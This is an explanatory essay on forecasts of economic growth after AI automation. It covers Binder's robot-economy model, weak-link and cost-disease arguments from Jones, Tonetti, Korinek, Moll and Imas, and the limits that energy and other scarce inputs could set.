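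Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots can repair machines and change tools faster than people but some stoppages are unavoidable. It would grow 80 to 159 percent a year, which is a continuous rate of 0.59 to 0.95. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human workers.

These rates require a much lower capital-output ratio than the American one, which is about 3. If 5 percent of capital wore out each year, a ratio of 3 would allow annual growth of only 28 percent, even if the economy reinvested all its output. But much of America's capital is housing, which doesn't help make more machines. Binder's economy builds mostly factories, machinery and metals, and gets much more output from each dollar of capital. With free labour and today's operating hours, his growth rate corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5.

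Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body would cost $30,000. If it worked almost every hour of the year in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work and pay for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, by his account, though some small ones sell for much less. He argues that they contain much the same materials as cars and should cost a similar amount once factories make them in large numbers.

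He bases his computing costs on the same estimate of the brain's speed as Erdil and Besiroglu. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, costs about $425,000 and could replace about 130 workers, since people work only about 2,000 hours a year. That is roughly $3,300 per worker, much less than the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated at 2023 prices.

The cost of machine workers matters less in Binder's model than in theirs, because robots and data centres make up only about 2 percent of output on his growth path. Growth depends mainly on factories and the machinery in them. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, growth with round-the-clock operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 before lags and resource costs. This test doesn't cover all the uncertainty, since the plausible range for the brain's computing speed spans four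 orders of magnitude. Binder accepts that needing 1,000 times as much computing could slow growth a lot, but he expects falling computing costs to solve this fairly quickly.

Binder repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 OECD members and found rates comparable to America's. He left out Ireland because multinationals distort its figures.

### How much construction time matters

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and this delay matters more the faster the economy grows. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year, an economy grows about fivefold in two years, so a factory that takes two years to build starts production in an economy about five times as large as when construction began.

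In the two-industry example, suppose every machine starts work one year after the factory finishes it. The machines that start work this year come from last year's smaller output, so growth falls from 40 to 28 percent. A two-year delay reduces it to 22 percent. The second year of delay reduces growth by less than the first because, when the economy grows more slowly, the previous year's output is closer to the current year's.

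Binder finds the same pattern in the full model. These figures assume round-the-clock operation, his standard robot and computing costs, and a wait of about five weeks for equipment. They leave out the higher cost of minerals and energy.

| Average wait for buildings | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 14 months |
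| 2 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders buy some materials at the start and others just before they finish. A two-year wait therefore corresponds to a four-year project. Most factories take one or two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder's standard case uses an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a one-year project, so it doesn't require crews to build as fast as Tesla did.

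The case for such fast doubling assumes that builders can start at once. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's article objects that a new mine typically needs more than a decade to go from exploration to a finished feasibility study, nearly two years for planning and permits, and over two and a half years for construction. Davidson replies that a three-year construction time doesn't limit the economy to one doubling every three years, since builders could start work on eight times as many mines in each cycle. He is right about construction, and the same reasoning explains why long lags slow growth in Binder's model without stopping it. But the argument doesn't cover exploration, because builders can't start more mines until they know where the ore is. It also doesn't cover permits, which both analyses leave out.

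### Why the first doubling takes longest

The growth rates so far are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which America's does not. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output but would be 17 percent on Binder's fastest path, and the share of basic metals would have to rise elevenfold. Like the two-industry economy with too many steel mills, America's would grow slowly until it had built up the industries it has too little of.

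Binder models this change with 71 industries and an imaginary planner who decides where every new machine goes. The planner has to keep every kind of consumption at today's level or higher, so living standards don't fall. Over a long enough period, the best plan hardly depends on whether the planner ultimately wants more electricity or more shoes. It is to build the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip can save time by going out of the way to reach a motorway.

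Energy is the slowest of the essential industries to expand, as it is already large and needs a lot of capital, so Binder uses the output of utilities to measure progress. Without construction lags, the times from the start of full automation are:

| Energy output compared with today | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
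| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

A more realistic version has round-the-clock operation, a six-month lag and an economy that saves half its output. Energy output then doubles in 4.3 years, growing about 17 percent a year on average, and doubles again in another 2.3 years, at about 35 percent a year. Even with a one-year lag and saving of 30 percent, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, or 11 percent a year. Binder expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, with competition for machinery and builders pushing up the prices of physical goods at first.

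No real planner could coordinate 71 industries so well, and markets would make mistakes. But the plan doesn't depend on the whole economy taking part. Suppose investors put a fraction f of today's GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. If it needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, its output will match today's whole economy after

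t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/f)

years. With g at 0.59 and v cautiously kept at 3, investing 13 percent of GDP takes four and a half years, and 1 percent takes just under nine. Investing only 0.1 percent takes less than 13 years, because compounding soon matters more than the size of the initial investment. So for Binder's argument, the growth rate of the automated sector is much more important than how many people invest in it at first.

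### Faster methods

Binder's basic model replaces workers with machines and changes nothing else. But a robot economy would have no reason to keep methods that suit human workers, so in the third part of the series he recalculates the growth rate with methods that suit robots. His central estimate is between 1 and 2 per year, which means output would double every four to eight months.

The change he trusts most is to stop paying for things that only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. This alone raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88, with construction times matching the fastest achieved today. He is less sure about the other three. AI could run every plant as well as the best-run ones. Firms could buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. And with robots doing a worker's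 job for about 8 percent of the wage, it would make sense to use more labour and less machinery. All four changes together give a rate of 1.28 to 1.41.

Old statistics support the point about labour. By Binder's calculation, the self-reproduction rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive equipment. This made sense as wages rose, but it increased the capital needed for each dollar of output. With cheap robot labour, some of the older methods would be better. If the model can choose methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and most of the other changes are included, it gives rates of 1.7 to 1.8. These are the least reliable numbers in the series, since few products from 1947 are similar enough to today's to compare.

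The fourth part covers new technology and the physical limit on how fast output can double. An economy that runs on solar power can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make as many new panels, even if nothing else limits growth.

### Building without local workers

A new industrial site today has to attract, house and often train workers, while a fully automated one would need land, materials, energy and a first delivery of machines. Binder concludes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", and that many countries with small populations have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. Guyana's oil boom relied on foreign equipment and skilled workers, but robots could supply the labour for such projects in many places at once. They could also build homes and hospitals. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard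 of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings.

He uses this to argue that regulation would slow the build-out but probably couldn't stop it. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to the next. If the United States held back, China might not, and even an agreement between the two would leave every other country free to go ahead and become much richer.

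The argument works better for a single factory than for a whole economy. The growth rates are for a complete set of industries that makes everything it needs, including its own chips. The equations would allow a tiny version of that set, but a real chip factory can't be made that small. A small country that welcomed robots would have to import many of its machines for years, so the countries that make them could still hold it back. It would also run out of land long before its output matched the world economy's. Competition between large countries is therefore a better reason to expect fast growth than the freedom to build anywhere.

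### What the forecast assumes

Binder's results depend most on full automation. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that full automation would follow once AI could do essentially all the work that people can do remotely. People already operate cranes, submersibles and surgical robots from a distance, so an AI with the same skills could too. He also points out that a self-reproducing economy needs machinists, builders and repair crews, but not robot waiters, doctors or teachers. He uses official descriptions of the needed jobs to see what they involve.

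More than half of the work either becomes unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6 percent is operating vehicles and other machines, and 8 percent is inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining third requires movement and skilled hands. About half of this manual work takes place in factories, which designers can arrange to suit robots. Another third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers especially hard to automate because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in awkward places.

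The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that robots will soon have hands good enough for this, since human dexterity depends on about 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of the hand. Binder answers that most jobs don't need such good hands. People with simple hook prostheses farm and weld, and robots remotely controlled by people can already fold laundry and load dishwashers. But these robots are slow, and the demonstrations include little heavy work or use of tools. Binder says he hasn't gone through construction work task by task, but he guesses that a few percent of the tasks would be beyond today's robots, mainly threading cables and working by feel where nobody can see.

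Binder thinks the few tasks left to people would not hold growth back for long. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he expects displaced workers to move to those tasks. With one task in 20 left to people, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that people could learn the work and would want to do it.

Binder's basic results are also too high because they assume that the economy reinvests everything, permits take no time, and investors always know what to build. He calculates that if people consumed half of all output, output would double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth at today's costs, and whether chip factories could expand fast enough is in dispute. But the basic model also leaves out new technology and better production methods, which would raise growth.

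Even if Binder's lower figure of 0.59 were six times too high, output could still grow 10 percent a year. But he measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. As machines made goods cheaper, people might spend most of their money on things robots couldn't supply, and real GDP could then grow much more slowly than the production of steel and machinery.

Binder concludes that the usual forecast of slow growth "is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". He accepts that this prediction may be right, but calls it a claim about technology rather than economics. That goes too far, because an economist could expect full automation and still forecast years of slow growth because they thought governments would withhold permits or people would choose to consume more. Vasco Grilo, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial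 explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Binder also doesn't predict when one would start, and writes that nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If it arrives after 2040, forecasts of at most 5 percent growth over the next 10 to 15 years could be correct even if his model is entirely right.

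## The case that the slowest tasks keep growth in single digits

Binder expects the few tasks left to people to matter little, because displaced workers could move to them. Many growth economists disagree. They accept that AI may soon do much of today's work far better than people can, but they expect total output to depend on the work it still can't do. They call a task a weak link if it is hard to speed up and hard to do without.

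Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal called an O-ring brittle. The quality of the shuttle's other parts made no difference. The economist Michael Kremer based a 1993 theory of economic development on the same principle. The history of computing also fits it, since a desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per head has kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year.

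### How slow tasks come to dominate

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is 0.5, production works like a journey with several stages, where making one stage instant saves only the time that stage took. If driving takes a third of the journey and a ferry takes the rest, infinitely fast cars would allow 50 percent more trips a day. Likewise, making a third of all production free would raise output by 50 percent.

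Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general rule. If machines make a share *s* of the economy free, and everybody else goes on doing the same work as before, output rises to

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

times its old level, where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by just under 1 percent if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. They also consider free cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, and put it at a third of GDP. That would raise output by 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent with 0.5, and to more than three times its old level with 0.75. In a later calculation that Conversable Economist reports, Charles Jones takes cognitive work to be half of all inputs and still gets a gain of 19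 percent, which is what the rule gives for an elasticity of 0.2.

The estimates of σ are therefore very important, and they vary. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and individual studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. But other economists have compared occupations and found values above one. With an elasticity of one or more, making even one task free could raise output without limit.

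Weak links also slow growth gradually, through what economists call Baumol's cost disease. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. Suppose two groups of tasks each account for half of spending, and output grows by 10 percent a year in one and 2 percent in the other. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output at first grows by almost 6 percent a year. After 10 years it grows by 4.5 percent, and after 25 years by only 3 percent, because the fast-growing tasks now account for just 13 percent of spending.

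Something like this has happened to computers. The share of American business income that pays for them rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computers are everywhere. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that the elasticity is well below one. This is reasonable evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, which couldn't do most office work by themselves, but weaker evidence about machines that can.

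### When displaced workers move

The calculations so far assume that everybody stays in the same job. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 100-fold, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If AI makes only half of all tasks free, the same calculation, again with an elasticity of 0.5, gives a fourfold rise. Output doubles because those tasks become free, and doubles again because each remaining task has twice as many workers. Fourfold is the upper limit, and reaching it requires all displaced workers to be able to learn a new job.

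For any share β of tasks, the maximum gain is (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)). The growth rate depends on how long this jump takes:

| Time taken to automate half of all tasks | Elasticity 0.5, workers move (4 times the output) | Elasticity 0.3, workers move (2.7 times) | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put (2 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15% a year | 10% | 7% |
| 20 years | 7% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 30 years | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.3% |

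Growth from other sources might add about two percentage points to each figure. When the change is complete, growth falls back unless machines have begun to take over more tasks.

The same technology could produce growth of 15 percent or 5 percent, depending on how fast firms adopt it. Earlier technologies took decades to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* People have taken up chatbots much faster, but using a chatbot for some of one's work is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm so that nobody has to do the work.

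### What past automation suggests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks but never get better at the ones they already do. The economists concluded that bottlenecks might restrain growth, though it could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

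Jones and Tonetti also account for machines improving, and use American data to estimate how fast they do. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and to judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. If machines had improved as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87 percent lower, because the slowest tasks would have held back output. This suggests that AI could speed up growth if it took over new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

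They then project this process forward, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In their fast case, machines everywhere improve at the pace of the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent in 2030, approaches 10 percent in 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

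These numbers are still changing. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent in the historical case. In the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones lowered that to 15 percent and raised growth in the fast case to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. He concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly". In the fast case, growth takes roughly 20 years to rise from 4 percent to 10 percent. That duration is more useful than the dates, which aren't forecasts, since the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent a year.

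The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the speed of automation a "heroic measurement". If automation actually went half that fast, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Even their fast case uses a speed from an industry's past, so it can't show how fast an economy would change if machines could learn new jobs as readily as people do.

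### Three scenarios for 2030

The lowest well-known estimate of AI's effect is from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated that AI could affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, that the average cost saving would be 27 percent, and that labour's share of the value was 53.5 percent. Multiplying these numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percent a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this with an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year with higher inputs and got 6.8 percent. Acemoglu's result is now mainly of historical interest because it depends on his 2024 assumptions about what AI could do and save, and higher assumptions give a higher result.

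Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a similar calculation inside a fuller model of the American economy. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published it in September. The model combines two strands of research, since Anton Korinek has written mostly about how AI could cause explosive growth and Charles Jones about what would restrain it. They set the elasticity at 0.5 and divide workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI can affect only these. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios:

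| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use with no person involved | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
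| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth figures are continuous rates, so 15.4 percent compounds to 16.6 percent over a year. In each scenario, more than half of the extra output comes from more machines and other capital, which investors supply because AI raises the return on it.

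In the extreme scenario, the share of all work done with AI would have to rise from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent three and a half years later, a twentyfold increase. Korinek and colleagues base the starting figure on their estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work. AI would also have to work alone in 90 percent of cases, while only about half of the current use of Anthropic's chatbot looks like that. And it would have to create no new tasks for people, although between 1987 and 2017 about one new task appeared for every two that machines took over. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario should be treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario already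 understated what the data show.

Wages in the extreme scenario show which work holds back growth. By 2030, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher, because builders and care workers have become scarce relative to what AI can supply. But office workers can't quickly become builders, and 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

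The model's most important omission is robots. In the model, AI can't take over any physical work, which is the main reason the projections stop at 2030. The model also leaves out most of the feedback from AI research to further automation. Including either would raise growth, at least eventually. But the model also omits the possibility that mass layoffs would reduce demand, which could lower growth.

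Even without robots, growth could stay high after 2030. Suppose AI made all cognitive work free and everybody who did it moved to physical work, with enough capital for them to use. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for workers who move gives a sevenfold rise in output, or 10 percent a year if it takes 20 years. With an elasticity of 0.3, the rise is fourfold, or 7 percent a year. So slow physical work would rule out two decades of double-digit growth only in combination with a low elasticity, slow adoption, or trouble moving most of the country's office workers into new jobs. Trouble moving them seems very likely, given the unemployment the model implies when AI takes over only about half of cognitive work.

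### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think that growth of more than 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They are not sceptical about the technology. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to go on exploding, and they show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth if machines replace labour. But they argue that such a result depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

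1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The assumption about spending describes cost disease from the customer's side. Moll and Imas list several things that could remain expensive and absorb people's money: work that is too messy to automate fully, "relational" goods, which people value because another person provides them, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. If people spent most of their income on such things, fast growth in everything else would add little to GDP.

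Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous, and they have bet money that growth won't reach 15 percent. They recommend thinking about how rich society will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy growing 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in that time. In the earlier example, growth is also 4.7 percent if AI takes 30 years to make half of all tasks free. Their baseline is more than twice the American average of the past 150 years, so they too predict a big break with history.

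Not all five assumptions have to hold. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent when AI does less than a third of the work and has no effect on physical jobs. Research contributes little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. This suggests that double-digit growth, at least for a year or two, doesn't require economy-wide automation or an explosion in technology. Binder's estimates for a robot economy don't need new technology either. The assumptions about spending and investment are harder to avoid, because even an economy that could produce ten times as much needs customers who want the output and investors who pay for the machines.

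The growth rates that Moll and Imas reject also differ a lot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, while his colleague Sholto Douglas advises people to expect the economy to double in some years of the 2030s. Their argument against yearly doublings is very strong, but it is less decisive against a few years of 10 percent growth, which would require only that changes Moll and Imas already expect happen fairly quickly.

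### Whether the weak links will last

Jones and Tonetti accept that full automation would remove the weak links. In their model, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. Otherwise, it eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at the remaining tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, though, nobody could tell the two outcomes apart for 75 years.

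The main disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do the remaining work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. It attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Charles Jones to timing, because his slow case implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later. It argues that robot software can now learn about as well as people do and mostly needs more data and computing power. It also shares Binder's expectation that industry can expand without the tasks that resist automation, such as caring for dementia patients.

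Even if he is right about industry, cost disease in work such as care could hold back GDP. His timing is also largely an extrapolation. AI has improved steadily on longer and longer computer tasks, and he claims the same will happen with physical tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises different objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where profits are highest. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers investors could increase directly, and it assumes that AI won't change how productive research is. These are fair criticisms of a model that relies on data from before capable AI. But Coey doesn't build an alternative, and concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than making them work.

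There is some evidence that tasks take longer to automate than experts expect. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that they do much besides reading scans, so automating part of the job made the rest more valuable. He also points out that driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later. In both cases the last part of automating the job has been slow, but both began long before today's AI, so it may not stay that slow.

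Physical work may be harder to automate for a deeper reason, known as Moravec's paradox. People evolved to see, walk and use their hands over millions of years, so these skills feel easy to us but are difficult to build into a machine. Mathematics feels hard because we did not evolve to do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. Machines can then do all cognitive work after about 12 years but all physical work only after 92. However, the example uses invented numbers and assumes that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If it doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips recently has, the 92 years would shrink to about 22.

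Some work could also stay with people even if robots were perfect, because customers may want a human teacher, nurse or athlete. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The formula for workers who move gives an idea of how large that majority must be. Growth of 10 percent for 25 years multiplies output by 10.8. If there were no other source of growth, machines would have to make the following share of today's work free within that time:

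| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | 70% | 81% |
| Everybody stays in the same kind of work | 91% | 99.6% |

If workers can change jobs easily, the economy could grow by 10 percent a year for a generation with people still doing 20 to 30 percent of today's work. If they can't, growth could stay in single digits even with people doing only a few percent of that work.

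## The case that energy and other limited inputs set the ceiling

Some physicists and economists argue that if machines eventually took over every task that now needs people, the limit on growth would only shift from labour to inputs that grow slowly, such as energy, land and minerals. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that once physical resources stop growing, the economy must eventually stop growing too. Garrett (2014), of the University of Utah, ties the world's wealth to its rate of energy use.

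The idea that scarce inputs limit growth is much older than AI. Murphy points out that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill all expected scarce land to end growth, though none of them foresaw what fossil fuels would do. Economists who model AI also take the idea seriously. Korinek and Suh's model can end in stagnation when matter is scarce, and *GATE* identifies electricity as a possible constraint on computing that its model doesn't fully capture.

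### How a limited input slows growth

Let F be the limited input and *b* its share of all costs. K stands for everything that investment can increase, including machine workers, and A for productivity. Output is then

Y = A K^(1−b) F^b

The growth rate of output is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, each weighted by its exponent:

g = g_A + (1−b) g_K + b g_F

In the long run, capital grows as fast as output. Replacing g_K with g and rearranging gives

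g = g_F + g_A/b

If F makes up a tenth of costs and grows by 3 percent a year, the economy also grows by 3 percent a year when productivity is constant. If productivity rises by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 13 percent a year (all rates are continuous). Productivity has this large effect because part of the added output is invested. A 1 percent productivity gain raises output by 1 percent, which eventually pays for 1 percent more capital. That capital raises output by a further 0.9 percent, the next round of investment adds 0.81 percent, and so on, for a total of 10 percent.

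With several limited inputs, *b* is their combined share and g_F their average growth, weighted by cost. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy argues that he doesn't think a shortage of any one raw material would prevent explosive growth, but expects many small bottlenecks to do so together. The formula gives this some support. If limited inputs made up a fifth of costs instead of a tenth, the same 1 percent productivity gain would add only 5 points to growth, for a total of 8 percent.

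But an economy can take a very long time to reach the long-run growth rate in this formula. Suppose an economy starts with capital worth one year's output, saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. As before, F accounts for a tenth of costs and grows by 3 percent a year, and productivity never improves. Growth starts at about 14 percent and is still about 10 percent after 25 years, although it eventually falls to 3 percent. So growth might stay in double digits for a generation even with a binding limit.

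### When nothing can replace the input

In that example, output per unit of F rises almost ninefold in 25 years. The equation allows this because it sets the elasticity of substitution between F and everything else at one, so more machines can always make up for less energy or land. In the strictest case, nothing can replace F. Each unit of output then needs a certain amount of it, and

growth of output = growth of F + growth of output per unit of F

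Extra machines and workers don't raise output here. If each year F grows by 3 percent and the economy uses it 1 percent more efficiently, output grows by about 4 percent a year, compared with 13 percent under the other formula.

Reality probably lies between the two. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, productivity stays the same and F again grows by 3 percent a year. Output could still grow by 10 percent a year, rising 10.8-fold in 25 years, but machines and other capital would have to increase 20-fold. F's share of costs would rise from 10 percent to 52 percent, and no amount of capital could raise output more than 21-fold in that time. So an input's small share of costs today is poor evidence that it will stay unimportant.

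F's rising share of costs could also stop the research loop from accelerating growth. On the estimate of research returns that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth keeps accelerating only while limited inputs account for less than 32 percent of costs. In this example, F's share would pass 32 percent once output per unit of F had roughly tripled.

### How closely energy use follows GDP

Energy is the obvious candidate for F, because all production uses it. Murphy applies the strict formula to energy. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year. Roughly 2 points of that came from using more energy and 1 point from a fall in energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP.

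If GDP per unit of energy rose by 2 percent a year, growth of 10 percent a year would require energy use to rise by 7.8 percent a year, since 1.10 divided by 1.02 is 1.078. After 25 years the world would use 6.6 times as much energy as now.

Cutting energy use per unit of output by 2 percent a year is near the best the world has done. According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, energy use has risen sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the Energy Institute's annual review first appeared, 75 editions ago. That means energy use per unit of output fell by about 1.1 percent a year. IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) finds that it is about 30 percent lower than in 2000, a decline of 1.4 percent a year. Power Technology reports that the improvement averaged about 2 percent a year between 2010 and 2019 but only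 1.3 percent since. IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimates that it was around 1 percent in 2024 and 1.8 percent in 2025, and puts India above 4 percent.

| Yearly rise in GDP per unit of energy | Precedent | Energy growth needed for 10% GDP growth | Energy use after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | World, 2024 | 8.9% | 8.4 times today's |
| 2% | World, 2010 to 2019 | 7.8% | 6.6 times |
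| 4% | India, 2025 | 5.8% | 4.1 times |
| 8.2% | None for the world | 1.7% | 1.5 times |

The last row assumes that energy use keeps growing at its 2025 rate, which the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts at 1.7 percent. In that case, GDP per unit of energy would have to rise sevenfold in a generation. In the more realistic rows, energy use has to grow three to five times as fast as it did in 2025. Even the United States has never sustained that pace over the long run. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on Murphy's blog Do the Math, puts the growth of US energy use since 1650 at 2.9 percent a year.

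GDP per unit of energy could grow somewhat faster than it has in the past. Fossil fuels supply 86 percent of the world's energy, but about two-thirds of that fossil energy is lost in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. If solar and wind power delivered the same useful energy without those losses, the world would need less than half as much energy in total. Spread over 25 years, this one-time saving would raise GDP per unit of energy by about 3.4 percent a year.

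Murphy is less hopeful, estimating in *Can Economic Growth Last* (Do the Math, 2011) that efficiency could perhaps double before engineers run into physical limits. Electric motors already turn about 90 percent of their energy into motion, and power stations that burn fuel can't improve much more than twofold. But improving by 2 percent a year for 25 years would raise efficiency by a factor of only 1.6, which is within even this estimate.

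Building robots on a large scale could raise energy use per dollar of GDP, because it would shift the economy towards metals, and smelting uses far more energy per dollar than office work does. While the build-out lasted, energy use might have to grow as fast as GDP or faster.

This shows how much energy fast growth would need, but not that the energy supply must grow slowly. Investors can build power stations and solar farms, so for some time energy behaves more like K than F, and in Binder's model its output doubles in just over four years. How fast power plants and grids could expand depends on construction. But nobody can add to the fuel in the ground, the sunlight that reaches Earth or the planet's capacity to get rid of heat.

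### Whether the economy could outgrow its energy supply

Some economists expect GDP to keep growing after energy use levels off, through activities such as counselling, art and professional services, which need few physical resources. They call this decoupling. Murphy tests the idea with an economy in which half of all activity depends on physical resources that have stopped growing. If total output keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, the physical share falls to 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two. At 10 percent growth, it would fall below 5 percent in 25 years.

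Murphy thinks it is absurd that the economy could keep growing forever after physical growth ends, because food, energy and materials would become almost free although everybody needs them and nobody can produce more. One rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He expects their share of spending to stop falling at some point, after which the rest of the economy can't grow either. If that share stopped at a quarter, a figure he admits is arbitrary, the economy could only double after physical growth ended.

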